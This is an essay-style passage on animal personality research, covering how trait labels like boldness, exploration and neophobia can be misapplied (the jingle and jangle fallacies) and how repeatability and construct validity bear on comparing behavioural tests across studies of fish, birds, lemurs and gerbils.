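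It is reasonable to use different names for tests with and without food. A hungry bird has a reason to come close whether or not the object interests it, so its hesitation is a sign of avoidance. Without food, the main reason to approach is interest in the object. This difference does not explain why tests without food have so many names.

High repeatability does little to help researchers choose between trait names. In *The effect of boldness on decision-making in barnacle geese is group-size-dependent*, Kurvers, Adamczyk and colleagues (2010) let 42 captive geese get used to an arena, then placed a new object in the middle. They recorded how close each goose came and how long it took to get within 50 centimetres. The repeatability over two tests was 0.82, which is very high for behaviour. They called the score boldness, but under the scheme of Réale and colleagues it would be exploration.

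The team then paired some of the geese with a companion that had learned the way through a maze. Geese with higher scores were more likely to pick a corridor before their companion did (p = 0.046, 28 trials). In groups with three trained companions, the score made no difference.

If the score measures boldness, the result in pairs suggests that some geese will risk acting alone, but if it measures attraction to new things, those geese may just have been more interested in the corridors. Earlier work had found that the score was unrelated to a goose's activity or to how it explored a new environment, so Kurvers and colleagues could rule out some alternatives. The name "exploration" would therefore mislead readers who take it to include exploring new places, but the earlier finding does not show that "boldness" is correct.

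### The sticklebacks and the empty compartment

Researchers can check some names with a control, a version of the test without the feature that the name refers to. Dingemanse and colleagues did this in 2007 with three-spined sticklebacks from Welsh populations, some of which lived alongside predatory fish. To measure shyness–boldness as a response to risk, they recorded how the sticklebacks explored when a predator was in the next compartment. As a control, they recorded the same behaviour when that compartment was empty.

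According to Carter and colleagues, the fish's behaviour did not differ to a statistically significant degree between the two versions of the test. Dingemanse and colleagues therefore dropped the name shyness–boldness and called the behaviour "exploration-avoidance of an altered environment". Both versions included a change to the fish's tank, and the fish may have been responding to that change.

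Without the control, researchers would have reported the score as a response to predators. Anyone who then found that it correlated with a separate exploration score could have reported a behavioural syndrome linking boldness and exploration, when both scores might have measured exploration. Pooling the score with genuine responses to predators would also have been a jingle fallacy.

The sticklebacks may still have reacted to the predator, despite the control. If the predator made some fish more cautious and drew others closer to inspect it, the average might not have changed. A stricter check would be to test each fish in both versions and see whether the same fish explored most in each. If they did, and the averages also matched, there would be little reason to think that the predator affected the score.

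A later test by the same lead researcher came closer to measuring a response to the predator, but it also included general movement. Dingemanse, Barber and Dochtermann (2020), in *Non-consumptive effects of predation*, introduced a live perch behind a transparent barrier and filmed each stickleback for ten minutes. They combined the measurements into a single shyness score, on which a fish counted as bolder if it moved more and inspected the perch more often. The day before, they had filmed the same fish in a new tank and combined its movements into a score for "exploratory activity". A generally active fish would tend to be rated as both bolder and more exploratory, regardless of how it perceived the perch.

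### One test that reflects several traits

Researchers can look for overlap by taking several measurements in one test and checking which vary together. Carter and colleagues reason that a test of one trait should produce one main group of measurements, but they say most tests produce two or more.

In their 2020 study, Dingemanse and colleagues also tested the sociability of sticklebacks by placing another stickleback behind the barrier. One group of measurements, which included how close the fish stayed to its neighbour, accounted for 40% of the variation. A second group, which reflected activity, accounted for 39%. The team used the first group as its measure of sociability and set the second aside because they did not want to measure activity. Another laboratory could use the same recordings to study activity without committing a jangle fallacy, because it would be using different measurements.

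The groups this method finds depend on what the observers record, so a team that takes five measurements of movement is likely to find a movement group. Principal component analysis, which Dingemanse and colleagues used, also constructs its components so that they do not correlate with one another. Finding two uncorrelated components is therefore not evidence that the animals have two unrelated traits.

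The same measurement may reflect different traits in different animals. In *Spatial neophobia is still not correlated with object neophobia*, Dusang, Henry and colleagues (2025) tested 26 wild-caught house sparrows after an overnight fast. They opened a divider to an unfamiliar cage that contained a familiar food dish and filmed the birds for an hour. Some sparrows went in and ate straight away. The researchers suggest that the test set hunger against fear of the new cage for these birds. Others went in at once but never ate, and they may have been exploring or trying to escape.

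All of these birds would get a short entry latency, but "low neophobia" might describe only the ones that ate. Dusang and colleagues concluded that this test is probably unsuitable for studying neophobia in house sparrows. Replacing "neophobia" with "exploration" would not solve the problem, because it would describe some of the birds no better.

Lighting can also make it unclear what a test measures. Rudolfová and colleagues point out that a brightly lit open field may frighten a rat, so its behaviour could reflect boldness as much as exploration, while a dimly lit plus maze may be mild enough to measure exploration. They tested 36 male rats in an open field, a plus maze and a T-maze, where they timed how long each rat took to leave an open arm for a closed one. Researchers have interpreted all three as tests of exploration.

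Individual rats behaved fairly consistently on some measures, such as the distance they travelled in the open field (repeatability 0.34). But the researchers found no link between the three tests. The study therefore provides no evidence that the tests measure one trait under several names, although 36 rats are too few to rule out a modest link.

### Are neophobia and neophilia opposites?

The words "neophobia" and "neophilia" suggest a single scale, with animals that avoid new things at one end and animals that seek them out at the other. Some early tests assumed such a scale. *A neuro‐behavioural model of neophobia* (Dorfman, Subach and Scharf, 2026) describes how experimenters opened a part of a maze or cage that had been closed and released the animal. They called it neophobic if it went into the familiar part and neophilic if it went into the new part. An animal with no preference was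 still placed in one of the two groups.

Many researchers now think that avoidance and attraction are separate processes. *Neophilia in wolves and dogs* (2025) points out that an animal that does not fear a new object is not necessarily attracted to it. The chipmunks that pushed a ball aside to reach the seeds beneath it seem to have been neither frightened nor curious. An animal that is both might repeatedly approach an object and back away.

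A single approach time cannot separate the two. Suppose, as a simplification, that an animal's readiness to approach is its attraction minus its avoidance:

readiness = attraction − avoidance

If readiness to approach is attraction minus avoidance, a bird with an attraction of 8 and an avoidance of 6 has a readiness of 2, as does a bird with an attraction of 3 and an avoidance of 1. Both approach equally fast, although the first is far more interested and afraid. O'Hara, Mioduszewska and colleagues (2017), in *The temporal dependence of exploration on neotic style in birds*, call this net tendency "neotic style" and use "exploration" only for what the animal does with the new thing.

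If a researcher has measured only approach time, "neophobic" and "neophilic" describe the two ends of the same score. Reporting that neophobic birds solve fewer puzzles and neophilic birds solve more would then be stating one finding twice. Treating it as two findings would be a jangle fallacy, even if avoidance and attraction are separate traits in the animal.

Researchers can use food to help separate neophobia from neophilia. *Seizing opportunities* (2025), a study of Goffin's cockatoos, describes a common procedure for neophobia, which compares how long a bird takes to feed beside a new object with how long it takes without one. The comparison accounts for some birds being generally slower to start eating. To measure neophilia, researchers offer the object without food and record how soon the bird approaches or how long it handles it.

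*Seizing opportunities* also says that different selection pressures may drive the two tendencies and that different genes may regulate them. For example, avoiding new things is useful where many of them are dangerous, while curiosity is useful where conditions change often. These are good reasons to expect species to differ in both tendencies, but they do not show that avoidance and attraction vary independently among individuals of the same species. The most cautious birds in a flock could also be the least curious.

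O'Hara and colleagues studied individual differences in nine species, four from the crow family and five parrots. They trained the birds to choose between two images on a touchscreen, one of which earned a reward. In two of the sixteen trials per session, a new image replaced the unrewarded one, and a bird that chose it over the rewarded image counted as exploring. The researchers also sorted the birds into four groups, from very fast to very slow, by how hesitant they had been at the start of the task.

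The groups did not differ significantly in how much they explored overall (p = 0.45), but they did differ in when. The fastest birds explored most in the first quarter of the task and the slowest in the last, so a single short trial would have made the slow birds look uninterested in anything new. On this evidence, calling a quick approach "exploration" confuses how soon an animal explores with how much.

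Some of what looked like exploration in this experiment may have been poor learning, because birds that more often chose the familiar unrewarded image also chose more of the new images. O'Hara and colleagues tried to correct for this. Tapping a new image is also much less risky than approaching a strange object.

Neophobia may not be a single trait either. An earlier study of house sparrows found no correlation between their responses to new objects and to a new place, but only one of its two tests included food. Dusang and colleagues therefore put food in both tests and still found no significant correlation. Both tests were repeatable, with values of 0.62 for the time taken to feed beside new objects and 0.67 for the time taken to feed in the new cage. The strongest correlation between the tests, 0.33, was between these two feeding times. With only 26 birds, however, the true correlation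 could plausibly lie between about −0.1 and 0.6.

Greggor, Thornton and Clayton (2015), in *Neophobia is not only avoidance*, warned that researchers use neophobia tests to measure anything from anxiety to wariness of predators. They regard neophobia as a fear behaviour that arises when an animal assesses something new, so avoidance alone does not show how the animal assessed it. Psychologists and behavioural ecologists had used different procedures and got conflicting results, and Greggor and colleagues thought it was unclear what the tests measured or what their correlations with other traits meant.

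More than a decade later, Dorfman and colleagues still find no agreed definition or measure of neophobia. They propose defining it by the brain processes that produce it. On their account, no stimulus is entirely new to an animal, because the brain immediately compares it with past experience. The animal avoids the stimulus if it resembles something the animal fears, whether innately or through learning. In their example, ravens may avoid a scarecrow as an unfamiliar object or as a possible predator, and an observer cannot tell which.

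If this account is right, neophobia has more in common with shyness towards predators than with a lack of curiosity. "Neophobia" and "shyness" might then partly be two names for fear, while neophilia would need a separate name. But the model is conceptual and draws mainly on research on mammalian brains. Even if one fear system produces both responses, individuals may rank differently in each, because each animal has learned to fear different things. The baboons' responses to a stuffed snake did not correlate with their responses to an unfamiliar food, which is hard to reconcile with a single scale of fearfulness.

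The evidence therefore favours several traits over a single axis from neophobia to boldness. The case for separating avoidance of novelty from attraction to it is persuasive in principle, but there is little direct evidence for this separation within species.

### What would show a true jangle

To show that two differently named tests measure the same trait, researchers need to run both tests at least twice on the same animals. The animals' lasting levels on the two scores must have a correlation close to 1, or to −1 if the scores run in opposite directions. A statistically significant correlation is not enough, since the goby tests' correlations of about 0.4 were also significant. The sample must also be large enough to rule out moderate correlations, and 26 sparrows are too few for that.

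The two scores should also respond to the same conditions and predict the same outcomes. If hunger shortens one latency, it should shorten the other, and if one score predicts survival, the other should do so about equally well. Suppose that the smell of a predator makes fish slower to leave a shelter but does not change how much they explore once out. The two scores would then need separate names, "boldness" and "exploration", even if they correlated strongly when there was no such smell.

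To test whether neophobia and neophilia are opposite ends of one scale, researchers would need to measure how much longer each animal takes to feed beside a new object and, separately, how long it handles new objects when there is no food. They would have to repeat both measurements with different objects. If there is only one scale, the animals with the longest feeding delays should almost always handle objects least. If the traits are separate, some animals should be indifferent, with short delays and little handling, and others should be both wary and curious, with long delays and a lot of handling.

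Among the studies of differently named scores, the one on wild marine fish comes closest to showing a true jangle, with a correlation of −0.94 between emergence latency and exploration. One trait under two names could produce that correlation as easily as a syndrome linking two traits could. Repeating both tests with and without a sign of danger could help distinguish these explanations.

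## What a correlation between two tests can and cannot show

A lack of correlation between two tests of "boldness" suggests a jingle fallacy, and a near-perfect correlation between a test of "boldness" and a test of "exploration" suggests a jangle fallacy, but both results can have other causes. Psychologists analysed most of these causes in the 1950s, and behavioural ecologists have since adopted much of their vocabulary.

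### Reliability and validity

A test is reliable if its scores are repeatable, and valid if it measures the trait the researcher has in mind. Carter and colleagues compare the researcher to an archer whose target is the trait. Reliability is how close together the arrows land, and validity is how close they land to the centre. A test can be reliable without being valid, just as an archer can put every arrow in the same wrong place.

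Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, describe reliability and validity as regions on one continuum. Agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait is evidence of reliability if the methods are very similar, and of validity if they are very different. Timing how long a fish takes to leave the same shelter on two mornings tests reliability. Comparing those times with how closely the fish approaches a live predator is nearer to a test of validity.

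Agreement between different tests of the same trait is convergent validity. A test also needs discriminant validity, meaning it should not agree too closely with tests of other traits. Campbell and Fiske's classic example of a failure is a 1936 study of a social intelligence test. Three of the test's subtests correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, and about as strongly or more strongly with subtests of general mental alertness. The results gave no reason to treat social intelligence as a separate ability, and doing so because it had its own name would have been a jangle fallacy.

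No single observation settles how bold an animal is, so researchers cannot check a boldness test against a definitive answer. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) addressed this problem for human attributes such as anxiety, which they called constructs. To judge whether a test measures a construct, they proposed looking at the whole "nomological network", the laws that, according to a theory, link the construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores behave as the network predicts.

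In their invented example, a test correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. They hardly correlate with social class or vocational aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

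This procedure works only if researchers accept roughly the same network. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another who also includes repressed hostility. The same evidence may convince the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it does not. Researchers who disagree about whether boldness includes reactions to novelty have the same problem. A strong correlation between a boldness test and reactions to a strange object supports the test if boldness includes reactions to novelty, and counts against it if boldness excludes them.

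### One drive or one apparatus?

Campbell and Fiske regard every test as a combination of a trait and a method. Some of the variation in scores comes from the trait, and some from unrelated features of the procedure. Two scores can agree only because they were obtained in the same way, which is called shared method variance. To separate the two sources, researchers need at least two traits and at least two methods of measuring each. The multitrait-multimethod matrix is the table of all the resulting correlations.

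One of Campbell and Fiske's examples comes from Anderson's 1937 study of animal drives. Anderson measured hunger and thirst in both an activity wheel and an obstruction box, in which an animal has to cross a barrier to reach an incentive. The numbers in brackets are reliabilities.

| | Hunger, box | Thirst, box | Hunger, wheel | Thirst, wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger, box | (0.58) | | | |
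| Thirst, box | 0.54 | (not given) | | |
| Hunger, wheel | 0.48 | 0.31 | (0.83) | |
| Thirst, wheel | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.87 | (0.92) |

In the wheel, hunger and thirst scores correlated at 0.87, about as strongly as each score correlated with its own retest. Between the wheel and the box, hunger scores correlated at only 0.48 and thirst scores at 0.33. A researcher who had used only the wheel might have concluded that hunger and thirst were a single drive. Much of the agreement probably came from the wheel, because some animals run more than others whether they lack food or water. Campbell and Fiske note that earlier work on laboratory animals had found such "apparatus factors", which were usually stronger than the psychological ones.

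They set four requirements for a matrix of this kind:

- Different methods of measuring the same trait should give clearly correlated scores.
- These correlations should be higher than those between scores that share neither a trait nor a method.
- They should also be higher than correlations between different traits measured by the same method.
- The traits should be related to one another in the same pattern whichever methods the researcher uses.

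The correlation between measures of hunger in different apparatuses (0.48) is higher than the correlations that share neither trait nor method (0.31 and 0.35), as required. The correlation for thirst narrowly fails this requirement. Neither correlation is higher than those between hunger and thirst measured in the same apparatus, which Campbell and Fiske thought was the usual result in research on individual differences.

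What counts as method depends on the researcher's purpose. For example, an animal's general tendency to run is a nuisance in a study of thirst but the main interest in a study of activity. Behavioural ecologists also have fewer methods than psychologists, who can combine questionnaires with ratings and observation. Carter and colleagues therefore recommend measuring several traits with several tests, but tests that all score latency in the same arena may still share much of their method.

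### The argument from a missing correlation

The case against treating two boldness tests as interchangeable usually has this form:

1. If two tests measure the same trait, animals' scores on them will correlate.
2. Scores on these two tests do not correlate.
3. Therefore, the tests measure different traits.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. But the evidence that two scores do not correlate is often a correlation that was not statistically significant, and the scores may still be correlated. With 57 animals, as in the baboon study, an observed correlation of zero has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.26 to 0.26.

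Two tests of the same trait should generally correlate. Cronbach and Meehl accept this but allow an exception when a second attribute raises scores on one test and lowers them on the other. Suppose an animal's score is its boldness plus its activity in one test, and its boldness minus its activity in the other. If boldness and activity are unrelated and have equal variance, the scores will not correlate, even though boldness accounts for half the variance in each.

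This could happen with real tests of boldness. More active animals would score higher on distance travelled, and they might score lower on how long they stay put while a threat approaches. Cronbach and Meehl add that testing such an explanation requires a separate measure of one of the two attributes. A team that suspected activity was influencing the scores would have to measure it elsewhere, for example in the home tank.

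Even when two tests truly do not correlate, the fault may lie with either test or with the idea of the construct, and Cronbach and Meehl say there is "no way to know" which. For example, Burns rejected the novel-object test for guppies, which did not correlate with two other tests, but those two may have only activity in common.

### How unrepeatable scores hide a correlation

Chance variation is a more common reason for tests of one trait to disagree. *How stable are personalities?* (Boulton, Grimmer and colleagues, 2014) gives the definitions needed to work out its effect. It splits both the variance of a single score and the covariance between two scores into among-individual and within-individual parts. The among-individual correlation is the among-individual covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two among-individual variances. The within-individual correlation is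 calculated the same way from the within-individual parts and describes momentary departures from each animal's average. It is positive if, for instance, a fish that is slower than usual in one test tends to be slower than usual in the other.

Because repeatability is the among-individual share of a score's variance, adding the two covariances and dividing by the total standard deviations gives the correlation that a researcher would observe, with R1 and R2 as the repeatabilities of the two scores:

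observed r = among-individual r × √(R1 × R2) + within-individual r × √((1 − R1) × (1 − R2))

Suppose that both tests have a repeatability of 0.4, which is typical for behaviour, and that the animals' long-term average scores on the two tests correlate at 0.8. If momentary fluctuations in the two tests are unrelated, the expected correlation between observed scores is 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.32. A study of 30 animals that found this value would have a 95% interval of about −0.05 to 0.61. The researchers could not rule out a correlation of zero, even though the two tests largely measured the same thing.

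About six in ten studies of this size would fail to find a significant correlation. Researchers would need roughly 75 animals to have an 80% chance of finding one. They could also give each animal each test four times and average the scores. The averages would have a repeatability of about 0.73, which would raise the expected correlation to 0.58. With 30 animals, the 95% confidence interval would then be about 0.28 to 0.78.

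The formula can also be used to estimate the among-individual correlation from the observed one. If two of the goby tests each had a repeatability of 0.6, near the middle of the range for repeat runs, and momentary fluctuations were unrelated between tests, their observed correlation of about 0.4 would imply an among-individual correlation of 0.67. The gobies' lasting differences may therefore have been considerably more strongly correlated than their scores were.

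A similar observed correlation can arise when the animals' lasting levels are unrelated. With both repeatabilities at 0.4, an among-individual correlation of zero and a within-individual correlation of 0.5 give an observed correlation of 0.30. This is close to the 0.32 in the earlier example, but here the tests share no trait. The scores might be correlated because the experimenter ran both tests on the same day, when some animals were hungry or stressed. Researchers who test each animal only once in each test cannot distinguish the two cases.

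### Mouse lemurs and swordtails

Repeatability can be extremely low, as in a study of wild grey mouse lemurs in Madagascar. In *Cognitive performance is linked to fitness in a wild primate*, Fichtel, Henke-von der Malsburg and Kappeler (2023) gave 194 lemurs an open-field test and a novel-object test. After each lemur entered the arena voluntarily, they measured exploration as how much of the next five minutes it spent moving around. Immediately afterwards, they put a toy car or a plastic Snoopy in the arena and measured neophilia as the number of times the lemur touched it in five minutes. In 83 lemurs, the repeatability was 0.263 for exploration and only 0.028 for neophilia.

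Even if the most exploratory lemurs were always the most neophilic, their lasting differences could add no more than about 0.09 (the square root of 0.263 × 0.028) to the observed correlation between single tests. Detecting a correlation that small would take more than a thousand lemurs. Failing to find a correlation between these two scores would therefore be almost no evidence about whether exploration and neophilia are different traits.

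Finding a correlation would not help much either. The tests took place one after the other in the same arena, so an animal's momentary state could affect both scores, and such fluctuations account for most of the variation when repeatabilities are this low. A within-individual correlation of only 0.2 would add 0.17 to the overall correlation, almost twice the most that lasting differences between individuals could contribute.

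The two scores did relate differently to other measurements. More exploratory lemurs were heavier and lived longer, but neophilia did not significantly predict weight or survival. This difference is weak evidence of two traits, because the neophilia score had a repeatability of only 0.028. A score with that repeatability can correlate at no more than 0.17 with anything that depends only on lasting differences between lemurs, so neophilia would have been a poor predictor whatever it measured.

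The repeatability of 0.028 is uncertain. If each of the 83 lemurs took the test twice, the true value could be as high as about 0.24, and lasting differences between lemurs could then contribute up to 0.25 to the correlation. Neophilic lemurs may also have died sooner (p = 0.057). If that result holds up, it would support treating the traits as separate, because exploratory lemurs lived longer.

Boulton and colleagues show how repeated tests can reveal a relationship that single tests would obscure. They gave 373 captive-bred sheepshead swordtails, a small freshwater fish, up to four open-field trials and four emergence trials at intervals of 56 days. Later, they gave 32 of the fish five more of each trial, four days apart. In the emergence trials, whether a fish left its refuge had a repeatability of only 0.055, and no open-field measurement had a repeatability above 0.192. Yet the among-individual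 correlations between emergence and the open-field measurements ranged from 0.304 to 0.577.

At these repeatabilities, an among-individual correlation of 0.577 would add at most 0.06 to the correlation between single trials. Almost any researcher who tested each fish once would have concluded that the two tests had nothing in common. The estimates call for some caution because the main analysis treated emergence, a yes-or-no outcome, as normally distributed, but a second method suited to such data also found strong positive correlations.

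Whether a difference counts as lasting also depends on how long the study runs. The repeatability of the open-field measurements was 0.188 to 0.458 when trials were four days apart, but 0.136 to 0.207 when they were 56 days apart. Two weeks of poor condition would look like part of a fish's personality in the short study and like momentary fluctuation in the long one. An among-individual correlation estimated over a few days may therefore partly reflect temporary condition.

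### When similar methods create agreement

Tchabovsky, Surkova and Savinetskaya (2024), in *Multi-assay approach shows species-associated personality patterns in two socially distinct gerbil species*, looked for consistency across contexts in 12 midday gerbils, a solitary species, and 9 Mongolian gerbils, which live in family groups. Each gerbil took three tests in the same arena, always in the same order. Every test began with the gerbil in an opaque box. After a minute, the experimenters opened the door and timed how long the gerbil took to put its head out and then its whole body. They treated both times as measures of boldness.

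The tests then differed. In the startle test, the experimenters dropped a noisy metal cylinder once the gerbil's head appeared, and later timed how long the gerbil took to sniff it, as a measure of exploration. In the platform test, the box stood on a raised, transparent platform, and they timed how long the gerbil took to climb down, as a measure of anxiety. In the stranger test, the arena held an unfamiliar caged male, and they timed how long the gerbil took to make contact with him, as a measure of sociability. A full trial took about 15 minutes, and each gerbil did two trials three days apart.

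Emergence latency, measured in every test, correlated between tests at 0.53 to 0.82 in midday gerbils and at 0.34 to 0.91 in Mongolian gerbils, although only three of the six correlations in Mongolian gerbils were significant. Tchabovsky and colleagues interpret this as consistency across contexts. They suggest that other researchers have missed such consistency by measuring different behaviours under one trait name, as with Beckmann and Biro's damselfish.

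However, the contexts barely differed when the gerbils emerged. The tests used the same box, arena, door and measurement, and were only minutes apart. In the startle test, the cylinder fell only after the gerbil had put its head out, so the latency to emerge cannot have been a response to it. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, these correlations are closer to a check of reliability than to evidence of convergent validity. Correlations between different behaviours were significant much less often, only two of ten in each species, though with so few animals, moderate correlations could easily have been missed.

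A principal component analysis also grouped the emergence latencies from all three tests into one component, which accounted for 45% of the variance. The team labelled it "Boldness", but it could also reflect something specific to the apparatus, such as how readily a gerbil leaves this particular box.

Because each gerbil did two trials, Tchabovsky and colleagues could separate the effects of lasting differences between animals from those of momentary fluctuation. The correlations between emergence latencies came mostly from lasting differences in midday gerbils, but mostly from momentary fluctuation in Mongolian gerbils. (The published sentence names the midday gerbil both times, evidently by mistake.) The strongest correlation, 0.91, was in Mongolian gerbils, and it may largely mean that a gerbil that was slow to come out in one test was still slow a few minutes later. A researcher who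 had run only one trial could have taken it for strong evidence of a trait.

### Floor and ceiling effects

Most latency tests have a time limit, and an animal still in its shelter at the end gets the maximum score. If many animals reach the limit, the test has a ceiling effect and cannot distinguish them. A floor effect is the same problem at the lowest possible score. Carter and colleagues ask whether the baboons that handled an unfamiliar food for longer than one study's 150-second limit were all equally bold.

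They link these effects to the strength of the situation. A very frightening test may make almost every animal hide until it ends, and a very mild one may make almost none of them hesitate. Neither test leaves much variation in behavior to correlate with anything else. The animals might still differ in boldness, and a test of intermediate strength might reveal those differences.

Boulton and colleagues dropped emergence latency because so many of their swordtails stayed in the refuge for the full five minutes. They recorded only whether each fish came out, which loses information. If readiness to emerge follows a normal distribution, scoring it yes or no reduces its correlation with another test by about a fifth when half of the animals come out, and by about two-fifths when only one in ten does. In the second case, an expected correlation of 0.32 falls to 0.19.

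Time limits can also create a correlation. In the gerbils' startle test, an animal that never left the box was given a score of 300 seconds for both "boldness" and "exploration", since it could not sniff the cylinder from inside. A few such animals would make the two scores correlate even if, among the gerbils that came out, the faster ones were no quicker to investigate the cylinder.

### Four ways to read two tests

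Carter and colleagues set out how the same result can support different conclusions, depending on what the researcher was looking for:

| Result | Researcher checking the tests | Researcher looking for a syndrome |
|---|---|---|
| The scores correlate | Both tests measure one trait | Two traits are linked, or the behaviour carries over between contexts |
| The scores do not correlate | The tests measure two traits | No syndrome exists, and the behaviour is specific to its context |

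These readings assume that the researchers have already established reliability and controlled for method variance. Few of the studies of boldness have done both.

Two teams reach different conclusions because they have different aims, but those aims are not evidence for either conclusion. Researchers who look for a syndrome usually begin by assuming that their tests measure two traits, so they cannot use their data as evidence that there are two. Carter and colleagues observe that researchers who expect a correlation and fail to find one usually conclude that the trait is context-specific. They could equally conclude that they had measured two traits, as the mountain chickadees' unrelated responses to a new object and a new room might suggest.

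The difference between "two traits" and "one context-specific trait" may be partly verbal. If a bird's rank in one test does not predict its rank in the other, both descriptions fit those results. Researchers could distinguish them by changing the context gradually, for example by adding more and more new objects to a familiar room. If each bird's behaviour changed regularly enough that its responses to the first few changes predicted how it would behave in an entirely new room, that would be some reason to speak of a single trait that depends on context. If the birds' ranks changed abruptly, that would favour two traits.

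### Does a third test settle the matter?

Carter and colleagues propose adding a third test, of a different behaviour. In their example, a researcher measures responses to a novel object, behaviour in an open field and aggression towards another member of the species. If the novel-object and open-field scores correlate but neither correlates with aggression, both tests measure exploration. If the novel-object score instead correlates with aggression but not with the open-field score, the novel-object and aggression tests measure one trait, such as boldness.

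If general activity or a shared method made the novel-object and open-field scores correlate, it would probably affect the aggression score too, provided that all three tests involved similar movement or scoring. These explanations are therefore less likely if the aggression score doesn't correlate with the other two.

A correlation between a novel-object test and an open-field test does not rule out a behavioural syndrome, even if neither test correlates with aggression. The novel-object test could measure boldness and the open-field test exploration, with the two traits linked to each other but not to aggression. The correlations would be the same if both tests measured exploration.

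A correlation between the novel-object test and the aggression test would be just as ambiguous. Carter and colleagues' own glossary gives boldness and aggression as an example of two traits that researchers could usually group into one factor, because they tend to correlate. The result might therefore mean that both tests measure boldness, or that one measures boldness and the other aggression, so researchers would face the original question again with a different pair of tests.

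In their example, Carter and colleagues expect tests of different traits not to correlate. This is stricter than Campbell and Fiske's standard, which requires only that such tests correlate less than tests of the same trait. The weaker standard suits animal studies better, because Garamszegi and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.2 between traits with different names.

Even when scores meet the weaker requirement, their correlations may fit either one trait or two. Suppose that the novel-object and open-field scores correlate at 0.4, and each correlates at 0.2 with aggression. One trait could explain these correlations if it correlated at 0.63 with each of the first two scores and at 0.32 with the aggression score, since 0.63 × 0.63 is about 0.4 and 0.63 × 0.32 is about 0.2. Two traits could explain them equally well if exploration correlated at 0.63 with the novel-object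 and open-field scores, and aggressiveness correlated at 0.63 with the aggression score and at 0.5 with exploration.

With three tests, the one-trait account has three adjustable numbers to explain three correlations, so it can usually be made to fit. A fourth test adds three correlations but only one adjustable number, which gives the account a real chance of failing. A good fit would still not show what the trait is. Another test helps most when the rival explanations predict different results for it, and whether they do depends more on theory than on the number of tests.

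### The objection that validity is about causes

Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden, in *The Concept of Validity* (2004), object to judging validity by correlations at all. They define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. This definition does not depend on how the scores correlate with other scores.

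If larger fish in a pond were always bolder, ruler measurements of the fish would correlate with emergence time, feeding under threat and survival exactly as scores on a perfect boldness test would. The ruler would still measure length, and no set of correlations from that pond could reveal the mistake of treating it as a boldness test.

The objection matters most where researchers infer a trait from correlations and then name it. Boulton and colleagues found that a single axis accounted for 64% of the lasting variation in their swordtails' behaviour. They interpreted it as boldness, but conceded that it could arguably be exploration or general activity. Testing more fish would estimate the axis more precisely, but it would not show which name is right.

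Defenders of construct validity can accept much of this. Carter and colleagues warn that a correlation between two behaviours does not prove that either one measures the intended trait. Cronbach and Meehl held that researchers can adopt a construct but never demonstrate that it is correct. Correlations can still be evidence about causes. If one trait strongly influences two repeatable scores, and nothing counteracts it, the scores should correlate by roughly the amount that the formula predicts. A large study that finds a much lower correlation counts against the claim that one trait strongly influences both scores.

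Cronbach and Meehl's network also includes evidence other than correlations between tests. They recommended experiments that change the attribute to see whether the scores change too. The stickleback control with the empty compartment was one such experiment, and experiments like it directly address Borsboom and colleagues' causal condition. Cronbach and Meehl also advised watching how people arrive at their answers. If pupils fail a mathematics test because they misread the questions, their scores need another interpretation.

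Cronbach and Meehl's example of the thermometer helps to reconcile the two positions. People first had reason to trust a column of mercury because its readings roughly agreed with what felt hot. They later found that the readings were more regular than their own sensations. On Borsboom and colleagues' definition, the thermometer was valid from the start because temperature caused the readings. Correlations helped people discover this, but the explanation of why heat expands mercury came later, from kinetic theory.

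Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that the main problem is that psychologists have neglected Cronbach and Meehl's advice. Few have used nomological networks to quantify construct validity, he says, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown, and even replicable results are uninformative without valid measures. Quantifying validity would expose weak tests that researchers now take on trust, but it would not fully answer the causal objection, because the ruler in the imaginary pond would also get an excellent score.

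Correlations are therefore better at ruling out a trait name than at confirming one, and they can rule it out only if the scores are repeatable and the sample is large enough. Some research does not need a trait name. Cronbach and Meehl point out that an employer who selects workers with a block-handling test need not care how well they handle blocks, as long as the scores predict something useful. Likewise, an ecologist can report that fish that leave a shelter sooner also disperse further, and needs evidence of construct validity only to call these fish bold.

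## Proposed remedies: validating tests, renaming traits or dropping labels

To avoid the jingle and jangle fallacies, researchers can check what a test measures before naming its scores, choose names that closely describe the test, or compare patterns of behaviour without naming traits. Psychologists have also developed ways to detect the fallacies in existing work, and some of these would suit animal tests.

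### Validating tests before naming the scores

Carter and colleagues recommend that, before testing any animals, researchers decide whether to run experiments, record natural behaviour against a list of defined actions, or ask people who know the animals to rate them. Researchers should also check that the test suits the species. An open arena may seem dangerous to an animal whose predators hunt in the open, but not to one whose predators hunt in dense cover. The design should avoid floor and ceiling effects.

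For each trait, the researchers then choose a main test and at least one other, and write down which scores should correlate and which should not. Once they have the data, they check each test's repeatability, its convergent and discriminant validity, and its ecological validity (whether it reflects something that matters in the animal's natural life). If the predictions fail, they re-examine the assumptions behind them.

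Without written predictions, researchers can explain a missing correlation afterwards by proposing a new trait, as the baboon team did with anxiety.

Unlike renaming traits or dropping labels, validating a test can justify a trait name. An ecologist who wants to claim that predators favour shy fish needs evidence that the score reflects how fish respond to danger, and renaming the trait does not provide that evidence.

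Validation takes many trials and many animals. A study of three traits, with two tests of each and two trials per test, needs twelve trials per animal, and the later trials may be less novel or less frightening than the earlier ones. Showing that a test correlates more strongly with another test of the same trait than with tests of other traits also takes a large sample, because it means comparing two correlations. Blötner gives an example in which two measures correlate with each other at 0.4, and with a third measure at 0.1 and 0.2. A sample of 500 was too small to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 0.1 and 0.2, but 950 was enough. For a difference of 0.2, about 250 would be enough. The studies of baboons, gobies and house sparrows had 57, 48 and 26 animals.

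Carter and colleagues suggest that a meta-analysis that accounts for how closely species are related could reduce this burden in the long run. It could identify the traits and tests that researchers have validated repeatedly, so that later studies could use a smaller set. This would help only if a test that measures boldness in one species also measures it in others.

### Testing for one trait with a latent-variable model

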